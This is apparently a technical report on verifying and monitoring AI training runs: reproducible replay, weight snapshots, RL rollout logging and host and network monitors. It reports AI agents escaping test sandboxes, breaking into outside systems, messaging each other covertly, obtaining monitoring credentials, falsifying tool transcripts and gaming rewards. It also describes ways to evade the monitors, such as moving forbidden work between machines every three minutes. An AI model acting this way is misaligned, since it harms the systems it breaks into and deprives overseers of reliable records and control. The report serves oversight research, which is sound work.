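The tolerance *ε* is necessary because GPU arithmetic doesn't repeat exactly. Computers round after every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the numbers. When rounding to three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 both times, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101. A GPU splits large sums among thousands of threads, and different types of GPU split them differently.

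In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the same software, the same random seed and every available setting for repeatable results. The three copies reached accuracies of 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%. They are equally good for most purposes, but their weights differ, so their hashes don't match.

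A replay of a large run can diverge from the original in more ways. Large runs add up gradients across thousands of GPUs, and a smaller trusted cluster would have to divide the model differently, which changes the order in which the gradients are added. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra largely in a 4-bit format and rounded some gradient values up or down at random, so a replay would also have to reproduce those random choices.

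The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that PyTorch may generate different random numbers from the same seed on different generations of hardware, so Reflection creates starting weights on the CPU when it compares clusters. Shavit's rule about starting weights would need a similar provision. When Reflection moves to a new cluster, it checks that the differences in loss average out to zero. That check is enough for engineers, but it would be unlikely to reveal whether someone had changed a few batches of data.

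Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that forgers can also exploit a tolerance to defeat proof of learning. Their own method uses no tolerance. They trained in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded the result of each intermediate calculation to 32 bits. The two GPUs' results differ only in the last few digits, so rounding usually makes them identical.

Rounding fails to make the two results match when they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. If both parties round to whole numbers and one GPU gets 2.4999 while the other gets 2.5001, one rounds to 2 and the other to 3, and the two runs then diverge. The developer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. But if the developer has 3.0001 and the auditor has 2.9999, an instruction to round down would give the auditor 2, although both would have rounded to 3 without it. So the developer records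 a direction only if the value is far enough from the number it rounds to.

The smallest safe distance was roughly a quarter of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. If the values were spread evenly, about half would need a log entry at that distance. Srivastava and colleagues shorten the log by adjusting the distance and encoding the entries compactly.

With this method, the researchers replicated training bit for bit on all three types of GPU tested. Two models can then be compared by hash, so the auditor doesn't need to store the developer's weights. The researchers estimate that proof of learning would take over 140 times as much storage if it compared the weights at every step.

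Exact results also make it easier to settle a dispute. The auditor repeats the whole run and builds a hash tree of its snapshots, as the developer has done. If the roots differ, the two sides compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first snapshot on which they disagree. For a million snapshots, this takes about twenty comparisons. A judge can then see who is right by repeating only the training between that snapshot and the one before it. Repeating the whole run takes the auditor about as much computation as the original, but a verifier could reduce this by combining exact arithmetic with Shavit's sampling of segments.

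The method is far from ready for a frontier model. The larger of the two models tested was GPT-2, with 117 million weights, and Beam is over 4,000 times that size. GPUs built for AI are also much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at the 16-bit and smaller formats that developers prefer. Rounding from 32 to 16 bits would be closer to current practice, but the experiments did not cover it.

A verifier could avoid part of the problem by replaying the training on the same type of GPU that the developer used. Software can make a single type of GPU repeat its results exactly, but this slows training considerably, and the developer would have to accept the slowdown during the original run as well. The trusted cluster would also need to stock every type of GPU that developers use.

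### True snapshots and undeclared models

If every hash matches and every segment replays perfectly, the verifier knows how one model was trained, but Shavit acknowledges that the verifier still can't tell from this whether the company trained others.

Missing cluster time may not reveal that an operator trained a second model, because large runs also lose time for ordinary reasons. In Beam's run, 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. The other five days went to failures, restarts, repeated work and 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. Another operator could claim similar losses and secretly train a model during that time. At the speed Beam reached when running smoothly, five days on 6,144 GPUs would provide over twice the computation used to train Chinchilla, the 2022 language model in the title of Shavit's paper.

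The developer's own snapshots would not reveal a secret training run, but the firmware's would. At one copy per chip every ten days, a secret run of about 31,000 chip-days would leave about 3,100 shards, and the developer would have to produce a matching transcript for any that the verifier asked about. A small job could go undetected, since ten chips running for one day have a 37% chance of leaving no shard. Even for large runs, Shavit's guarantee applies only to those that use at least twice the permitted computation, because a shard saved before the run passed the limit does not prove a violation.

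This protection burdens honest developers, who must keep a transcript of every job on the monitored chips, however small. Without a transcript, the verifier can't tell whether a shard of weights comes from a small experiment or a huge run.

Weight copying also covers only chips with the right firmware. Shavit notes that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Some newer chips would be exempt too, because the same hardware also runs climate models and other scientific work, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. An operator with 10,000 monitored chips and 2,000 exempt ones could train the declared model on the monitored chips, with a flawless transcript, and a forbidden model on the others. Snapshots of the declared model would not reveal the forbidden one.

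## Recording what models do during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts at tasks such as repairing a program or finding a file. A list of the training data therefore does not describe RL as fully as it describes pre-training, which it covers fairly completely. Developers often give the model tools, including a command line and a browser, and its use of them can affect other computers. Snapshots and loss figures would not show these effects, so the developer needs a record of the attempts.

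### From an attempt to a weight update

Large RL systems often divide the work between two groups of GPUs. One group runs a recent copy of the model and generates attempts, while the other updates the weights. An attempt, also called a rollout, typically goes through these stages:

1. The model receives a task and writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought), along with messages and tool calls.
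2. A separate program, the harness, runs each tool call in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of time.
3. A grader, which can be a simple test or another model, scores the result. The score is the reward.
4. The finished attempt waits in a buffer until the second group of GPUs has enough attempts for a batch. These GPUs then change the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

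The buffer is a convenient place for a monitor because the system already has to store completed attempts there. Other machines can read a copy while training continues. The copy is also small. If each attempt is a million tokens long, at about 4 bytes per token, 10,000 attempts occupy 40 GB, compared with 14 TB for one snapshot of a model with a trillion weights.

A copy from the buffer can contain:

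- the task and all messages
- the chain of thought
- the tool calls and the output that the model received
- the reward, and the version of the weights that produced the attempt

The rollout buffer does not show everything a tool call causes. A command that starts a script appears as one line, even though the script may contact a hundred servers. Records of network requests have to come from the network equipment, and records of new processes, changed permissions and restarts have to come from the software that runs the sandboxes. These logs also cover attempts that crash or that the developer filters out, which may never reach the buffer.

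Transcripts from evaluations don't reach the buffer either, because evaluations give models similar tasks only to measure performance, with no weight update afterward. A developer who wants to record them as well has to copy transcripts earlier, where the model's output leaves the first group of GPUs.

### Warnings in the training logs

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, this happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities.

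The first signs had appeared during training in May, when agents (models working through a task with tools) began leaving each other messages on a shared service and some gained internet access they were not supposed to have. An internal team noticed both in late May. In late June, a security tool raised an alert about an evaluation, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. Another alert in early July led to repairs, and testing resumed two days later. The alert that stopped the evaluation came on 19 July, eight days after agents had first obtained data from inside Hugging Face.

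All three alerts came from infrastructure monitoring, although the transcripts contained plenty of evidence. OpenAI later reviewed millions of attempts and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs behind the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, so training had reinforced it.

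OpenAI has given two slightly different accounts of what it monitored at the time. The technical report says that OpenAI had focused on internal coding work rather than on research workloads. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eight days earlier, says that frontier RL runs had also been a focus, but that monitoring did not cover every run with tools. Monitoring now covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident.

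Anthropic had an automated review of its RL environments, the combinations of tasks, tools and graders that models train on. But by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It froze all changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that models could obtain by cheating. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

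Anthropic's gap was also in evaluations. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In July, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, all during evaluations in a third party's environment. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

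An Anthropic experiment suggests that training records could have provided such a warning. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulated tests, this model attacked systems outside its task, while the same model without this training misbehaved less. A normal run would have a much smaller share of flawed environments, so the experiment shows that cheating in training can cause such behaviour, but not how much cheating it takes.

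### Checking before or after an action

After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A modified version now runs in Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments. Some of the riskiest environments were still on hold at the end of August, pending manual review or an updated classifier.

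Anthropic does not say how much delay these checks cause. If each check took 200 milliseconds and an attempt included 500 tool calls, the checks would add 100 seconds, which would matter little in an attempt lasting several hours. False alarms could be more disruptive, because each one ends a task.

Checking actions one at a time can also miss a problem that only becomes apparent over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from testing a long-running model in which steps that looked acceptable individually together bypassed a security control. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they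 missed to be low in severity. It published no figures, and the model did not necessarily repeat the same actions in the replays.

During RL runs, OpenAI checks attempts while they are in progress but does not hold up every action. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to free up space in its context window. If the reviewing model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the available transcripts in more detail. It can run code to examine the evidence and then alert a person.

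Monitoring takes a lot of compute. In August, OpenAI estimated that it required roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, meaning the compute used to run models rather than update them. If half of a run's GPUs generate attempts, monitoring requires 10% more GPUs for the whole run. OpenAI does this voluntarily, although the overhead is far above the 1% that Shavit had in mind.

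The estimate may be out of date. In August, the first stage was a set of small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token and passed on anything suspicious. By the end of October, frontier RL runs skipped this stage and went straight to the reviewing model. NDTV Profit attributes the change to the "sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the classifiers missed too much or raised too many false alarms.

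OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. However, the first half hour starts when the monitor flags the problem, which may be long after the agent acted. If a turn lasts two hours, up to three hours could pass before anyone pauses the run. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would reduce the maximum delay to an hour and a half. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines for RL, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend a system that can pause the affected run automatically.

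Some evidence suggests that the new monitoring is fast enough. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. In this replay, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from the sandbox, over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test, though, because OpenAI already knew what to look for.

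More convincing evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in training briefly reached the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One success does not show how often the monitor misses something. For some other workloads, OpenAI does a further review of a random 5% of the activity that passes the first stage, which helps find missed cases. Frontier RL runs skip the first stage, so this sample does not cover them.

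After this incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed RL training on 1 October, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The ban on internet access should also make the network logs easier to interpret, because any live outside connection is now a violation.

Late detection can do a second kind of harm in RL, because the model may already have learned from the attempt, but this harm is easier to undo. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, one of several signs that it was gaming its rewards. The company went back to an earlier snapshot and discarded three days of training. A developer could avoid such losses by holding finished attempts in the buffer until a monitor has read them, but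 the weights would change in the meantime, so the attempts might be out of date.

| Time of the check | Delay | What can happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Before each tool call | Every call waits | Nothing, if the check recognizes the problem |
| At intervals during an attempt | None until someone pauses the run | Minutes or hours of further actions |
| In the buffer, before the weight update | Finished attempts wait | Harm to other systems, but the model has not learned from it |
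| After the run | None | Harm to other systems and learned bad behaviour, which may mean discarding days of training |

### Keeping the monitor separate from the reward

A monitor's findings become less reliable if they influence the reward. If a model gets a lower reward whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore say that automated graders should not see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express.

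Developers have broken this rule by accident. Anthropic found that misconfigured software had exposed the chain of thought to training in a fraction of its runs. OpenAI made a similar mistake in some of the RL training for its recent models and published an analysis of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis.

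A classifier that blocks actions can create the same problem. If a blocked attempt earns no reward, the model has a reason to learn how to avoid the classifier. Anthropic says it modified the version it uses in RL to prevent this, but doesn't say how. It could, for example, discard the blocked attempts so that the model learns nothing from them, but cheating that the classifier missed would still earn a reward.

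### What outsiders could reconstruct

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could learn about the Hugging Face incident from the records OpenAI gave them. These were about 1,300 transcripts with the full chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the shared service that the agents had used as a message board.

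From these, they established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They would probably not have learned this from network logs alone.

The researchers checked the two records against each other by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the messages, but gaps in the transcripts reduced the share of activity they could see to a little over 90%. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. Even if all 100 messages had matched, as many as 3% of all messages could have been missing from the transcripts.

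The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them. Verifying how quickly a monitor would have reacted requires exact timestamps, so developers should record them from the start.

More seriously, some transcripts were false. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications.

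OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI was referring to different attempts or different logs.

Either the operator or the model under observation may try to falsify RL transcripts. Infrastructure logs from outside the sandbox can help expose this, but the model may still be able to access them. In July, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping transcripts in write-once storage, which, like a hash commitment, protects only against later changes.

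The researchers could not read 1,300 transcripts themselves because many were millions of tokens long. They relied on agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, the researchers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An outside verifier would do better to use a model from another developer, at least as a second reader.

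The researchers also had limited access. OpenAI gave them more data on several occasions when they asked, but they could not search its infrastructure directly or run the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report and allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought. The earlier incidents in training were outside the agreed scope, so their report contains little about how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

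In August, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on a review of Anthropic's own incidents. In October, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This outside scrutiny was valuable, but finding vulnerabilities is different from reading the records of a training run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported broader monitoring, including of all internal deployments with tools. As of mid-November, neither company appeared to have published terms giving outside evaluators regular access to training logs.

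## Monitors that run beside the training program on each machine

Most of the records described so far come from software that takes part in training, so they stop when that software freezes. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) therefore puts an observer in a separate process on the CPU, where it can still compare the ranks' progress after training has hung. The comparison is necessary because every healthy rank waits for the faulty one, and a healthy rank may be the first to report an error.

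A monitor that runs beside the training program can detect an idle GPU or a network card that is sending less than usual, but it normally has no access to the loss, gradients or weights. Engineers accept this limit because they often only need to know which of a thousand machines to replace. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding the faulty machine by hand at ByteDance took over half an hour on average and sometimes days.

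### Counters and probes

The simplest host monitor is a background service that reads counters the hardware and operating system already keep. For example, the network card counts packets, and Nvidia's DCGM software reports each GPU's activity, temperature and power. The service reads these values at regular intervals and sends them to a database. This takes little work, but the service can easily miss a problem that begins and ends between two readings.

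Meta (2022) open-sourced a service of this kind, called Dynolog. It collects counters continuously and can also record a detailed trace on request. According to Dynolog's documentation, one command can trace hundreds of GPUs at once. Meta later extended the collector to its own AI chips and other accelerators (@Scale, 2023). Tracing is less separate from training than counter collection is. PyTorch's *Automated trace collection and analysis* (2023) explains that tracing relies on hooks in PyTorch's optimizer code, so the training framework has to support it, though engineers don't have to edit their own scripts.

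eBPF is a feature of Linux that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel first checks that a program will finish and will not access forbidden memory. The administrator attaches the program to an event, such as a timer tick or the start of a particular function, and the kernel runs it whenever that event occurs. Training programs use Nvidia's CUDA library to start work on a GPU and its NCCL library to exchange data between GPUs. Probes on a few functions in these libraries can therefore record what the program is doing without any change to its script, whereas TrainCheck has to insert code into the program.

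*SysOM-AI* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eBPF system that has run on over 80,000 GPUs at Alibaba for more than a year. On each machine, a timer ticks 99 times a second. By default, one tick in ten records the CPU's call stack, the list of functions it is in the middle of executing. Other probes record when the program starts a GPU operation or calls NCCL. To reduce data, the probes count identical stacks inside the kernel instead of passing on every sample. An ordinary process collects the counts every five seconds, and a central service later works out the function names.

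In one case at Alibaba, a rank entered every exchange 0.6 milliseconds late and slowed the seven others in its group. All the GPUs showed 100% utilization and the network showed no errors. An engineer using an ordinary profiler spent two days on a false lead. With call stacks from the eBPF probes, the diagnosis took about ten minutes. They showed that the late rank's CPU was handling incoming network packets on the same core as its NCCL communication.

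Over six months, the system helped explain 94 confirmed problems that existing tools had not detected. Zheng and colleagues do not say how many problems it missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

eBPF also reveals little of what happens inside a GPU, as *LatencyPrism* (2026) points out. *gpu_ext* (2025) extends it to the GPU itself, but its monitoring tools slowed a small language model by 3% to 14%, which is too much for permanent use in a large run.

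*eACGM* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025), an academic prototype, places eBPF probes on Python, PyTorch, CUDA and NCCL and also reads the GPU's own counters. It learns which combinations of readings are typical, for example over the past hour, and flags any that are not. The researchers trained GPT-2 on two machines with six GPUs each and injected faults. They report accuracies between 65% and 85%, but their data contained about five normal samples for every abnormal one. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 83% of the time, and only the result for network communication was better than that.

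### How Minder finds the faulty machine

Minder, ByteDance's fault detector, has monitored the company's training jobs for over a year. Each machine reports 21 plain counters once a second, and Minder uses the most informative ones. It can't apply a fixed limit to each counter because normal values differ between jobs. In Deng and colleagues' example, a GPU temperature of 70 degrees Celsius is normal at a high clock speed but suspicious at a low one.

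Minder instead compares the machines in one job with each other. Large training jobs divide their work evenly, because a machine with more work would delay the rest. Each copy of the model receives an equal share of the batch, and engineers try to split the layers and the calculations within them evenly too. So over a second or so, all the machines should compute, wait and communicate in much the same way.

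A fault at ByteDance shows which counters are useful. In a job on 128 machines, the internal link between one machine's components slowed from 6.4 to 4 gigabits per second. Data piled up in that machine's network card, which began sending pause packets to make other equipment stop transmitting. Network throughput soon fell from 6.5 to 4.9 gigabits per second on every machine, and the whole job ran slowly for 40 minutes. Throughput was of little use for finding the cause because it had fallen everywhere, but the faulty machine could still be identified because it sent far more pause packets than the others.

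Suppose eight machines do the same work. Minder rescales each counter to a range from 0 to 1, and the pause-packet reading is 0.1 on seven machines and 0.9 on the eighth. Minder then proceeds as follows:

1. It adds up each machine's distances from the others. Each of the seven healthy machines differs by 0.8 from the eighth and by nothing from the rest, so its total is 0.8. The eighth machine differs by 0.8 from all seven others, so its total is 5.6.
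2. It compares each total with the average, which is 1.4. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals spread, is about 1.6. The eighth machine's total is therefore about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If this exceeds Minder's threshold, the machine becomes a suspect.
3. It moves on by one second and repeats the calculation. It raises an alarm only if the same machine remains the suspect for four minutes, which filters out brief fluctuations.
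4. If no machine stands out, it tries the next counter.

The real system compares short series of readings, for example eight seconds long, instead of single values, and uses a small neural network to remove noise from them. Noise matters because the score depends on how closely the healthy machines agree. In the example, the eighth machine would score 2.6 even with a reading of 0.2, because the other seven readings are identical. With real counters, noise could easily hide such a small difference.

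After an alarm, ByteDance's cluster software replaces the machine and restarts the job from a recent snapshot. Deng and colleagues report a reaction time of 3.6 seconds, but this covers only fetching and processing the data. If Minder runs every eight minutes, as in their example, and a fault must last four minutes to trigger an alarm, the alarm could come up to 12 minutes after the fault begins, which is still much faster than a manual search.

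In a test on 150 faults from jobs on 4 to over 1,500 machines, Minder found 88% of the faults, and about 90% of its alarms were correct. The test included only faults for which engineers could later confirm the responsible machine, so it may have left out some of the most difficult cases.

Minder doesn't read the training program's own figures, but ByteDance has since combined them with machine-level data. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that monitors the loss and gradient norm and also reacts if a job's network traffic stops for ten minutes.

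### When the comparison fails

According to Wang, comparing ranks works only when a fault makes the affected rank behave differently, the faulty ranks are a minority among their peers, and the job contains peers that do equivalent work.

A fault that affects all machines equally violates the first condition. At Alibaba, a software update made every rank write far more detailed logs, which slowed a large job by 10%. No rank stood out, so the engineers found the cause only by comparing the job's call stacks with those from before the update.

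Groups of faulty machines are also hard to detect. If two of the eight machines in the example had a reading of 0.9, each would score only 1.7 instead of 2.6. If four did, all eight totals would be equal and wouldn't show which half was faulty. Zheng and colleagues flag ranks that lie more than two standard deviations above the average, and warn that this works less well if a majority slows down. But if the slow ranks are all equally slow and the rest all run at the same speed, the rule stops working once a fifth of the ranks are slow.

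Even a fault that affects a small group of machines is hard to locate with Minder if the effects spread quickly. When a network switch restarts at ByteDance, it disconnects a group of machines, 32 out of 600 in one environment. These machines exchange data with so many others that the disruption reaches the rest of the job within milliseconds, but Minder reads its counters only once a second. Such cases make up less than 1% of the faults at ByteDance.

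Uneven work is probably a more common problem. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes that the earlier study of stragglers at ByteDance attributed them mainly to unequal pipeline stages and Python's garbage collection, not faulty hardware. A machine that is slow because it has more work would look faulty to Minder, but replacing it would not fix the slowdown.

One remedy is to compare only ranks with the same role. At Tencent, *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this using a table of which ranks to compare for each type of operation. The number of suitable peers ranges from 6 to 192 in the training runs that Wang lists. SCOUT also makes the peers repeat identical work beside the live job, so that any remaining difference is more likely to come from the hardware.

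### Timing individual operations

Minder can identify a faulty machine but not the operation that has slowed down. ByteDance's MegaScale, which the company described in 2024 after training a model on 12,288 GPUs, already recorded more detail. But *FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MegaScale's engineers had to modify the training framework to record it, and that they examined the resulting timelines by hand.

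FLARE, also known as XPUTimer, is Ant Group's attempt to automate this. It times every call to selected operations, rather than sampling at fixed intervals. These operations include large matrix calculations, exchanges between GPUs and a few Python functions, such as loading data and clearing memory. Recording everything would produce too much data. In one job on 512 GPUs, PyTorch's profiler wrote a 5.5 GB log for every training step. FLARE wrote less than 1 MB per GPU in a test on 16 GPUs.

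FLARE compares a job with earlier healthy jobs, so it can find slowdowns that affect all ranks equally. One of its measurements is the time between the CPU requesting a GPU operation and the GPU starting it. A long wait is a good sign because it means the CPU has queued plenty of work in advance. If something delays the CPU, the queue empties and the GPU starts each new operation almost immediately.

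In one job on 256 GPUs, this measurement showed that a developer had mistakenly switched on a timer from another monitoring tool. To get exact times, the timer repeatedly made the CPU wait for the GPU. Switching it off made the job about 2.7% more efficient. The problem had not been apparent from the job's overall speed.

Ant Group has used FLARE on a cluster of over 6,000 GPUs for more than eight months. In one week, FLARE reported lasting slowdowns in 11 of 113 jobs, and the researchers confirmed nine of them. Their stated false positive rate of 1.9% corresponds to two errors among 104 healthy jobs, which implies that FLARE missed no lasting slowdowns. One of the false alarms came from a job with images of different sizes, which gave the ranks unequal amounts of work.

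FLARE's tracer is less independent of the run than Minder because it runs inside each training process. If the process crashes, the tracer stops too, although the central server treats the missing signal as a sign of trouble. If the process only hangs, the tracer can still use a debugger to read how far each connection had got in the current exchange. The connection that completed the fewest steps points to the faulty GPUs. In tests on 16 GPUs, finding the fault this way took between 29 and 309 seconds. Conventional network tests can take over half an hour on a cluster of a thousand GPUs.

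### Small tests and large clusters

The companies run these monitors on thousands of GPUs, but most measured the overhead on far fewer.

| System | Reported overhead | GPUs in the overhead test | Largest reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder | No figure | None | About 10,000 GPUs in one job |
| FLARE | 0.43% for language models | 1,024 | Over 6,000 GPUs |
| ARGUS | Under 2% | 8 and 32 | Over 10,000 GPUs |
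| SysOM-AI | 0.33% at the default setting | 2 | Over 80,000 GPUs |
| eACGM | No figure | None | 12 GPUs, as an experiment |

FLARE's figure is the most convincing because it comes from a test on 1,024 GPUs, enough for one delayed rank to hold up many others. The figure for SysOM-AI is much weaker. Zheng and colleagues measured 20 steps of a model with 1 billion weights, which take only about 1.3 seconds at the reported speed of 15 steps per second. The monitor collects its data every five seconds, so the test could have missed the collection. The measured slowdown was also no larger than the normal variation without sampling.

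Minder's analysis runs on a dedicated server and doesn't slow the training machines. Something on those machines still has to read the counters and send them to the database. Deng and colleagues don't say how much time this takes, but it is probably very little. Even so, delays can add up across a large job if a service interrupts each machine at a different moment, as happened with Python's memory clearing.

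More detailed tools can slow a training run or make it fail. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, PyTorch's profiler lengthened each step by 20% to 44% and eventually used up the available memory. When they left Nvidia's Nsight Systems running permanently, the run on 8 GPUs produced invalid numbers at the tenth step and the run on 32 GPUs hung, neither of which happened without the tool.

ARGUS avoids these problems partly by handing its data to a separate process on each machine. That process reduces about 10 MB per rank per step to 2.7 KB by keeping only the number of calls, the typical duration and the 99th-percentile duration for each type of GPU operation. The full traces go to cheaper storage for later inspection. SysOM-AI collects about 400 TiB a day across Alibaba's clusters, or over 5 GB per GPU.

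### Who controls the host

A separate process can survive a crash of the training program, but it has little protection against the machine's administrator, who can stop the service, remove its eBPF probes or replace it with a program that sends invented values. The kernel's checks on eBPF are meant to protect the kernel from faulty probes, so they don't prevent this tampering. Deng and colleagues call Minder's counters "out-of-band", but values such as CPU and disk use normally come from the host's operating system.

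Some ways of avoiding the monitors require no special privileges. In SysOM-AI, the training job reports to the monitor which process belongs to which rank, and it could report this falsely or not at all. The NCCL probes also depend on the data layouts of particular versions of the library, so a job with its own communication library could leave them with nothing to record.

Another weakness is that Minder replaces a missing reading with the nearest available one, so an operator could hide a brief irregularity by withholding the readings. A verifier would have to record every gap and ask for an explanation.

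Host monitoring is more useful where the monitored party does not administer the machine. A cloud provider that gives its customers only restricted containers can run a monitor that they cannot switch off. But a customer who rents a whole server usually has full control of it and can disable anything the provider installs there. An outside verifier who can't trust the provider either would need proof that the host had started the approved software and that nobody had altered it since. That proof depends on the security of the firmware.

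ARGUS obtains Python call stacks by reading the training process's memory from outside. A monitor with permission to do that could also read training data or weights while they are in host memory, so a developer would want to inspect the monitor's code and limit what it sends.

The accuracy figures are very little evidence of how well these monitors would detect dishonest operators. Minder's 150 test cases were ordinary faults, such as memory errors, which do not adapt to the detector. An operator could study the rules in advance and, for example, avoid Minder's four-minute limit by moving unauthorized work to a different machine every three minutes.

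Even a perfect fault detector could miss a forbidden training run. If the operator trained a forbidden model evenly across the eight machines in the example, their readings would match and Minder would report nothing. Minder also compares only machines in the same job, so it would not detect a secret job elsewhere in the cluster. To find one, a verifier would have to use the counters to work out what kind of computation each machine was doing, or compare the host's reports with flow records from network switches that the host's administrator does not control.

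## Reading a run from network switches and management processors

A network switch can keep flow records of the data it forwards. Each record lists the sending machine, the receiving machine, the amount of data and the time, but not the contents. Encryption doesn't hide much of this, because the switch needs the addresses to deliver the data.

Such records reveal a lot about training because the traffic is regular. According to *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), a study of data-centre network design, training traffic comes in bursts and is predictable even in detail, whereas ordinary cloud traffic is predictable in bulk but random in detail.

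### Four machines, one of them late

Suppose machines A, B, C and D combine their gradients in a ring, in which each machine sends data to the next and D sends to A. A switch records the following:

| Flow | First burst | Second burst | Third burst | Data per burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4.0–5.0 s | 9.0–10.0 s | 14.0–15.0 s | 30 GB |
| B to C | 4.0–5.0 s | 9.0–10.0 s | 14.0–15.0 s | 30 GB |
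| C to D | 4.0–5.0 s | 9.0–10.0 s | 14.0–15.0 s | 30 GB |
| D to A | 4.3–5.0 s | 9.3–10.0 s | 14.3–15.0 s | 30 GB |

An observer who knows nothing else about these machines could reason as follows:

1. The four machines exchange large amounts of data with each other and hardly any with other machines, so they probably belong to one job.
2. The bursts recur every five seconds. Each one is probably the exchange of gradients, and a training step ends shortly after the burst does.
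3. All four machines send the same amount, and only near the end of the step. Each probably holds a full copy of the model. If they held successive layers, they would also pass intermediate results back and forth during the step.
4. D always starts 0.3 seconds late. The others can send their first pieces of data, but then they have to wait for D.

If D kept up, the exchange would take 0.7 seconds and the step 4.7, so the delay takes up about 6% of the job's time. The records do not show why D is late. It could have an overheated GPU or more work to do.

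The observer needs precise times to find the delay. With one reading per second, all four machines would appear to send 30 GB between the fourth and fifth second, and D would look normal. With one reading per minute, even the bursts would disappear into an average of 6 GB per second. Training software also tends to keep its connections open for the whole run, so a switch that wrote one record per connection would summarize weeks of training in a single line. The switch therefore has to start a new record at short intervals.

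Recording only a random sample of packets does less harm. If each packet holds 4 kilobytes, a 30 GB burst contains about 7 million packets. A sample of one in 10,000 would still include over 700 of them, or about one per millisecond.

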